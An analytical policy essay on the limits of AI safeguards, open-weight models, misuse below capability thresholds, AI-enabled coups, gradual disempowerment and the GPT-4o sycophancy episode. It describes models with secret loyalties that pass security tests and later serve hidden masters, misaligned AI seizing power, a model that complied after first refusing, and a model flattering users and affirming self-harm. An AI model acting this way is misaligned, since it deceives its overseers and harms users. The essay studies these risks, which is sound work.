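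Developers answer this by combining several safeguards. Astra, for example, failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's deceptive cyber requests. If a separate filter missed 10% of harmful requests, and its mistakes had nothing to do with Astra's, the share that got past both would be:

0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85%

The 10% figure is invented, and assuming independence is probably too optimistic. A false story that makes an attack look like legitimate work may well get past both the model and the filter. In the worst case, the filter misses everything the model misses, and the share stays at 8.5%.

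The published record since then is mixed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. In its September 2026 report, the company describes criminals who used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. It also concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in a group of surveillance cases. In one, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

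The strongest point in the defenders' favour is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against cyber misuse. This could be because thresholds direct the strongest protection to the most dangerous models, but it could also be because attackers found the older models good enough, or because misuse of the newer ones was harder to detect. There is less public evidence on biology. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and strengthened the relevant safeguards in its latest models.

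### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards at the point of access work only when people use a model through its developer. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, remove its refusals and use it without monitoring.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates the lag from an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

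For cyber abilities alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

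Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The safeguards on these models are weak even before anyone removes them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai published it. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested, although CAISI did not measure whether the answers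 were correct. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work at all.

Defenders of thresholds have two good replies. The first is that the real gap is probably wider than the averages suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, it was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models.

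The other reply is that delay is itself valuable. If a closed model can find a browser flaw months before any open one can, the browser's makers have those months to repair it. Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would bring a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. These dates are only a rough guide. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability, and its cyber results cannot be applied to biology. The delay also helps only if people use it for repairs, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to install updates.

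On this view, the fourth premise holds for several months at a time but not permanently. A threshold policy therefore gives people time to prepare rather than lasting protection. That may be enough for software, which people can patch. It helps much less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software, and vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare.

Some people dispute that open release is a net loss for security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

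The law does little to close the gap. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open models. Several leading open-weight models also appear to be below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 4.2 × 10^24. The European Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but by then people might already have downloaded thousands of copies.

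### Misuse below every threshold

Even if all four premises were true, a great deal of misuse would remain. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. They describe these harms as well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The usual capability thresholds, for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, cover none of these harms.

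The omission follows from how developers choose their thresholds. OpenAI's criteria, for example, require a danger to be both new and disastrous. Fraud is old, and a single fraud is rarely disastrous. California's law has a similar gap. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and these frauds are arguably a million separate incidents.

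The usual defence is that this is a sensible division of labour. Threshold policies deal with rare disasters, while the developer's usage rules and the criminal law deal with everyday abuse. Much of the law does exist:

| Misuse | EU AI Act | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The ban on harmful manipulation might cover a system built to deceive people. Providers must also mark generated content. | Fraud is already a crime, with or without AI. |
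| Intimate imagery without consent | From 2 December 2026, a ban covers generators intended for such images and some that lack adequate safeguards. | An EU directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise the sharing of harmful sexual deepfakes by June 2027. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing them a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. |
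| Unlawful surveillance | Bans cover scraping faces to build recognition databases and inferring political opinions from biometric data. Some police uses are high-risk. | EU data-protection law restricts the use of data about a person's politics, religion or ethnicity. |

The difficulty with fraud is mostly enforcement. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. The people who run such a network are already breaking the law, and a duty to label their messages will not deter them. Machine-readable marks could help a bank or a dating site spot AI-generated photographs, but only if the criminals use a tool that adds the marks and nobody strips them out.

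Surveillance is harder, because the person responsible is often an official and the work may be legal where it takes place. According to the same report, a consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. A Chinese office that once needed many teams of analysts to gather intelligence on religious groups now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In another case, a user had Claude name ten private Chinese citizens as targets for police "control".

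None of this requires an ability that a threshold would detect. The model wrote software, translated, summarised and sorted people into categories, which are among the most common uses companies sell these models for. A developer cannot remove those abilities without ruining the product, so it has to judge what each user is doing with them.

The EU AI Act would not cover most of these cases either. It generally applies when a system is on the EU market or its output is used in the EU, and it exempts systems used exclusively for national security. Its ban on inferring political opinions applies to biometric data, so it does not cover sorting people by what they write online. The main protection against such misuse for a dissident in Mali or China was the usage rules of a private company, Anthropic, which enforced them by banning the accounts, sometimes only after the system had done a good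 deal of work.

The monitoring that developers build to protect their most dangerous models can also help them enforce their usage rules, by finding fraudsters and spies. But a usage rule is not normally a condition of release. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require the developer to add safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model would help with a biological weapon. None of the three has a capability threshold that requires the same for help with compiling lists of dissidents.

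The new European ban on intimate imagery comes closer to such a requirement, because it demands safeguards against a specific misuse regardless of how capable the generator is. But it has the same weakness as the threshold policies. It may not apply to a generator that needs significant technical modification to produce the images, and anyone with the weights can make that modification.

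## Concentration of power

Safeguards against misuse limit what a developer's customers can do with a model, but they rarely limit the developer itself, or the people it exempts, to the same degree. Some researchers consider this a danger in its own right, because a capability that is too risky for the public could also give the few people who have it too much power over everyone else.

### Four meanings of the phrase

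People use "concentration of power" for at least four different things:

- **Market dominance:** one or a few companies supply so much of the AI that others rely on that customers and rivals cannot discipline them.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group can use the strongest models and nobody else can.
- **Seizure of power:** company insiders or officials use AI to take control that no law gives them.
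- **Gradual loss of influence:** ordinary people come to matter less to the economy and the state, although nobody set out to take anything from them.

Each of the four can happen without the others. For example, five equally successful developers might all supply the same army, and a monopolist might sell to everyone and obey every court. If concentration of power means control that others can no longer check, market dominance doesn't qualify as long as a competition authority can still break up the dominant company. But market dominance can make the other three more likely.

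It is unclear how long dominance in AI would last. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, points to how quickly new AI companies have appeared. In *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, the economic consultancy Fideres accepts that the leading model rarely leads for long, but warns that the tools around it may lock customers in. The housing-benefit authority, for example, could probably replace the model behind its assistant in a few weeks, but replacing the case files, templates and staff training built around one supplier's product would take much longer.

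A temporary lead could also become permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading country or company could use its advantage to file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulation in its own favour, and that explosive growth could leave wealth in even fewer hands. Some simple arithmetic shows how growth can widen a gap. If two economies follow the same path and one is ahead by a fixed amount of time, its relative size is roughly:

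ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

When output doubles every 20 years, a one-year lead makes the leader about 3.5% larger. The same lead would make the leader twice as large if output doubled every year, and 16 times as large if it doubled every three months. These figures assume the follower can't catch up by copying, but today it often can, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

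### Three routes to a coup

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people in most fields would remove this obstacle. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, interviewed Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, about the report. It describes three routes:

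1. Loyal workforces: a head of government or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
2. Secret loyalties: the leaders of an AI project train its models to serve them covertly. The models pass their customers' security tests, enter the armed forces or the civil service, and later act for their hidden masters.
3. Exclusive access: a few people in a company or government have sole use of models that surpass experts in strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking. They use these to gain power until they can stage a coup.

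*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models before release, gives an example of the third route. In it, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Nobody oversees their use of it, and they begin using it to pursue personal goals.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set and enforce rules against such uses, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

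A coup of this kind would require AI far more capable than today's. No army could replace its soldiers with current models, and armed forces are slow to buy new equipment, so there is good reason to doubt that such a coup is close. The case for delaying precautions is weaker, because a leader who already commands an obedient AI workforce has little reason to accept them.

Another objection is that rivals would have models nearly as good. This objection works fairly well against exclusive access, if the rivals learn what is happening in time. It doesn't work against secret loyalties, because they spread through products that customers choose to buy, and the products' maker doesn't need to be far ahead.

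A well-trained model might also refuse to help. But the people most able to stage such a coup are those who train the model or can order others to. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers' internal tools can be less restricted than their products, and that insiders might modify a model without permission. Refusals also raise a problem of legitimacy. A company whose model refuses orders from an elected government has some power over that government, and it won't always be obvious which of them is breaking the law.

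A human coup and an AI takeover may not be separate dangers. In a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, titled *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that someone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to check it. If so, safeguards against one danger would partly protect against the other.

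### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to seize power and AI capabilities never jumped suddenly. Economies and states serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a large part of the reason is that economies and states need people's labour, which is easy to overlook because they have always needed it.

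In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP. Most of the economy is therefore people producing things for other people. If AI does the work more cheaply, people earn less and have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. If its police and army are automated too, protesters can no longer hope that some officers will refuse orders.

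Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-driven industries outbid them for land and energy. The absolute form could lead to human extinction, but the relative form might be harder to resist because the economy would be growing and public services might well improve.

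Economies, states and cultures can keep one another in check, but the connections between them can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both politics and public attitudes. Attempts to repair the damage can also backfire. If a state pays an income to everyone whose job has disappeared, those citizens depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

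The second objection is that people would notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that no company or country can easily stop alone, because rivals that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete it.

The history of technology is harder for them to answer, because they acknowledge that labour's share of American GDP has stayed remarkably stable for over a century despite extensive automation. They respond that earlier machines took over specific tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in general. That may be right, but it is a prediction about machines that don't exist yet. People's rights also don't depend only on their usefulness. Retired people keep their votes, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built before AI replaces human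 labour could survive the change.

If AI systems were faithful to their users, they might warn people and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates, which would represent people's interests, among their possible remedies. But they argue that aligning individual systems is not enough, because each can do what its owner wants while society moves in a direction nobody chose.

This makes the process very hard for either kind of rule to catch. Forty housing authorities could each run an assistant that meets every requirement of the EU AI Act, with a competent person overseeing it. Together they might still replace so many caseworkers that nobody is left to resist an unlawful order, even though no single assistant is at fault and no model has passed a capability threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the trend directly, for example by tracking the share of major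 corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. They also propose limits on AI autonomy and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps and concede that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping the process.

### What the rules cover

Of the three developers' policies, Anthropic's comes closest to addressing seizure of power. Its automated-research threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now it tests only for automated AI research, which it says is easier to assess and could quickly lead to automated research in the other fields.

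At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop anyone from getting around it, including the chief executive, whom few companies' rules treat as a possible attacker.

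But this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for several problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. Logs can reveal abuse only if someone independent of the abuser reads them and can act. Under the same policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, but they must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

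Anthropic makes one exception if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold. It then promises to require a strong argument "along the lines of" the industry recommendations, and to delay development if necessary. The promise therefore applies when exclusive access is most dangerous. It lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, a judgment the company makes itself.

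An earlier change, by contrast, weakened protection against insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Until then, it had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model's safeguards than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model would therefore add little to that risk. This is reasonable for biological weapons but doesn't apply to a coup, where a single insider may be enough.

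The other rules mostly approach the subject indirectly:

| Rule | Closest provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thresholds for AI self-improvement | Severe harm means deaths, injuries or economic damage, so a bloodless seizure of power does not clearly count. |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Thresholds for AI research and harmful manipulation, and security against theft by insiders | An executive with authorised access does not need to steal anything. |
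| EU Code of Practice | Concentration of power is one of the examples in its wider list of risks. | It is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk includes serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. | A coup that people direct closely does not fit, nor does one with few casualties and little damage. |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties for many systems used in policing, courts, public benefits and elections | Systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes |

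A coup by a handful of people could well count as severe, plausible and new under OpenAI's criteria, but it would be hard to measure, which makes it hard to write a capability threshold for this danger. A test can show that a model plans military operations better than any general, but not how many people control the model, and the danger depends on both.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act deliberately excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The EU treaties make each member state solely responsible for its national security, and lawmakers argued that other laws, such as international humanitarian law, suited military AI better. If an agency also uses such a system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose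 models, so a developer that sells its model to both the public and an army still has its duties under the Act for that model.

Even so, the exclusion leaves many of the systems that matter most for a coup outside the Act. The Act does not require an army that replaces its officers with AI to undergo a conformity assessment or keep records for an outside authority to inspect. National constitutions, parliaments and courts may provide other checks, but their strength varies by country, and someone planning a coup would try to weaken them early.

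### Who gets the dangerous models

Preventing misuse conflicts most clearly with preventing concentration of power when a developer restricts a dangerous model to users it has vetted. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release and provided access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the first partners, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic.

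OpenAI restricted only GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions, not the whole model. There is a strong case for both decisions, because they give software makers time to fix flaws before criminals can find them and let the developer withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

The first objection to restricted access is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose the recipients themselves, and an organisation they leave out has no obvious way to appeal. A bank in the programme may be able to repair its systems months before a rival outside it. Partners could also learn about weaknesses in software that their competitors and other governments use. The developer itself keeps the full capability, so restricting access can protect the public from criminals but not from misuse by the developer.

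The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose each organisation with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the model or letting it leak, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n organisations does so is:

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of misuse is then about 1% with 10 organisations, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. Opening a dangerous model to everyone would therefore make misuse almost certain, but going from one holder to ten adds very little risk. Even ten holders could do a good deal to prevent an abuse of power, since each could see what the others were doing and use the same capability to defend against it.

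The parties given access to the model would have to be independent of the developer. Ten companies that use the model on the developer's servers, under contracts the developer can cancel, are a weak check on it. A better group might include a court's technical advisers, a parliamentary oversight body, a public safety institute in another country and a rival company, some of them with access the developer could not end on its own. This is close to what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mean by sharing with several independent parties. It would be awkward in practice, because such bodies would need expert staff, expensive hardware and good security.

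Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the choice of users away from developers. They propose three tiers of access, run by public bodies such as national AI safety institutes:

- Learning: models of limited capability that anyone can use, ideally with published weights.
- Exploration: stronger models for research and business, with registration and monitoring that become stricter as capability increases.
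- Frontier: the strongest models, only for vetted organisations with a legitimate need, with records of all use.

A model's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its stated use and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these factors indicated, so a company could not get a powerful agent into the learning tier by calling it a teaching aid.

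The proposal would make selection more accountable, since a public body can publish its criteria and courts can usually review its decisions. But few people or organizations would have access to the strongest models, and the government would decide which ones. If officials are seizing power, a national licensing office could help them, for instance by refusing access to the opposition or to independent journalists. Toh and Jain also suggest an international standards body for the criteria, which would help only if governments obeyed it.

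The most radical alternative is to publish the weights. Toh and Jain accept that open models reduce dependence on a few suppliers and spread economic value beyond established firms, but they oppose publishing frontier models because nobody can control the copies. Their argument is persuasive for a model that could help to make a biological weapon, but less so for a model whose main danger is that only one company has it.

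The length of a restriction also matters. A developer that limits access for a few months, while software makers repair their products, has little time to turn its advantage into lasting power, but one that restricts each new generation of models indefinitely gains a permanent lead. Developers could make their restrictions easier to accept by announcing an end date or the conditions for lifting them.

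### Do the rules entrench large firms?

Some critics think safety rules concentrate power by keeping new competitors out. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, a 2025 article in the American magazine Reason, argued that Anthropic would face less competition if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, got the regulation he wanted. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar charge and stresses how much money Amodei has at stake. The investor David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

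Amodei's interests are a good reason to examine his proposals closely, but they don't show who the proposals would burden. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That doesn't answer the charge of entrenchment, because an industry can thrive with very few firms. Air travel is safe and popular, yet two companies build most of the world's large passenger jets. Much of that concentration comes from the cost of designing an aircraft, but certification is expensive too.

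Fixed costs are a heavier burden for small firms, as critics argue. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the one that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The lower set-up figure is 19% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, and about 0.0002% for one that takes in €100 billion. Many firms already have such a system, so the typical cost is probably lower.

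Experience with Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, also gives the critics some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect in May 2018. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by about 17%. The effect faded later in the year, so the study is some evidence that compliance rules can favour large suppliers even when the rules apply to everyone, but not that the change lasts.

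Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to prevent this with revenue thresholds, so the heaviest duties directly raise costs for the leading companies and not for start-ups. The EU has tried to prevent it with lower fines and simpler documentation for small firms. Anthropic also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

The charge of entrenchment is therefore weak against the state laws. It is stronger against the EU's high-risk duties, since a small company that makes recruitment software must meet most of the same requirements as a large one. For developers of the most advanced models, the cost of training is probably a much larger obstacle than paperwork. If a model costs $200 million to train and $4 million to assess, the assessment adds 2% to the cost of training.

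The American exemptions leave small companies with very capable models outside the rules. They also give a start-up close to the revenue limit a reason to sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. A rule that no start-up could satisfy, such as a licence that requires years of safety records, would carry the greatest risk of entrenching incumbents.

### Competition law and agreements between rivals

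Competition law deals with market dominance more directly than the AI Act does. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *EU Competition Law Is Becoming the Real AI Regulator*, the European Commission used this article in June 2026 to make Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants, and gave it five working days to comply. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets standing rules for the largest online platforms, but ICLE notes that the Commission does not expect that law to solve every competition problem in AI.

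Competition laws can keep a market open, but they are not designed to stop a seizure of power. A company may legally dominate a market as long as it does not abuse its position. An executive who secretly used a model to plan a coup would break many laws, but probably not competition law.

Competition law can also get in the way of safety. If one developer pauses, its rivals may overtake it, so an effective pause may need several developers to agree. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to mediate or narrowly permit such talks, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

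Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a company's lawyers might object to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like one of these.

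A safety justification might not help even if a court weighed both sides. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, and the Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that loses such a case has to pay triple damages.

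The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but the pause may not hold. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A version in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, is easier to defend. But the features that make a pause credible, such as notification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

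Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their precautions, delaying its own work if necessary. It makes this promise alone, so there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If several rivals published matching promises after discussing them privately, a court might infer an agreement.

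Huijts, a competition lawyer, distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination to limit output or protect established firms. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful under Article 101, the EU's rule on agreements between companies, as long as they do not keep newcomers from entering or expanding. That condition also guards against entrenchment. If the leading developers agreed on a test that only their own laboratories could run, they might make AI safer but also shut out new rivals.

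Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, because rivals could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He prefers official guidance on which safety agreements are acceptable or, best of all, a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, and the leading firms would no longer decide among themselves when to stop. As of June 2026, he saw no sign that Congress would soon pass one.

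## Requirements that nobody stated

A law that made every frontier developer stop at specified thresholds would still cover only the dangers that somebody had specified. Tests and inspections of every kind have this limit, which leads to a short argument:

1. An assessment checks a system against stated requirements.
2. Nobody states some of the requirements that the system has to meet.
3. A system can therefore pass its assessment and still fail the people it affects.

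The first premise is nearly true by definition, although good assessors also spend some time exploring a system without a checklist. The second is a claim about how people build and regulate AI, so it needs evidence. The conclusion is only that such failures can happen. How much they matter depends on how common they are and whether anything else catches them.

A requirement can go missing in at least three places:

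- The designers of a particular system leave it out.
- A law states a duty in general terms, but nobody has written the technical standard that would explain how to meet it.
- A policy lists the dangers its authors will track, and one is not on the list.

Once somebody mentioned claimants in hospital, the supplier of the housing-benefit assistant could fix the first kind of gap in an afternoon, but the other two kinds can take years to fix.

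### Missing from the design

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems between 2012 and 2021. They argue that critics of AI, as well as its sellers, too readily assume that the systems in use work. They also found "working" hard to define. A product can fully meet its vendor's specification and still not solve the problem if the vendor specified the wrong thing.

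One example is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its owner could silence with a wave of the hand. Its maker, Nest Labs, discovered in testing that other movements could sometimes silence it too, and recalled it in 2014. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, so the design also needed a safeguard against silencing the alarm by accident.

A British case did far more damage. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent somebody else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results, although it lacked the expertise to check ETS's findings. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If that is the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS misjudged roughly 340 to 10,200 tests. About 12,500 people appealed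 and 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the accusation.

The Home Office wanted to find cheats and apparently set no comparable requirement to protect honest students. Raji and colleagues conclude that the system was not designed to prevent false accusations, though they admit they do not know how ETS tuned its software.

These cases show that the second premise is sometimes true, but not how often. Raji and colleagues selected them because something had gone wrong, and many were ordinary malfunctions. Idaho, for example, set limits on disability assistance with a formula built on corrupt data, which breaks a requirement any engineer would recognise. The officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results. A working appeal would have been especially useful because it can correct errors nobody predicted.

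### The flattering update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote them.

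The cause was partly a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat looked good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of ordinary users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to it, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the experts had no score to support their concern, and OpenAI decided to launch.

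OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. Even a few days mattered because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had stated this requirement, so it is not a pure example of an unstated one. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that in the February 2025 version, OpenAI wanted models to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise. In the same month, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company had begun collecting prompts to test how well models followed each principle. But avoiding sycophancy was not yet a condition of release,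 so "stated" in the first premise has to mean stated where the assessors will check it.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, though it concedes that its tests will not catch everything. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The promise is more useful than the added tests, because an expert who feels that something is wrong may have noticed a requirement before anybody can write a test for it.

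### Duties without standards

European product law usually states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards. Recognised European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets a listed standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

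Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. If the benefits assistant handled 100,000 claims a year and got 97% right, it would recommend the wrong result for 3,000 households. The Act does not make clear whether that level of accuracy is appropriate.

According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties.

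The first harmonised standard, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work. The others were still in development that month. The draft standard on record-keeping is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1*. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

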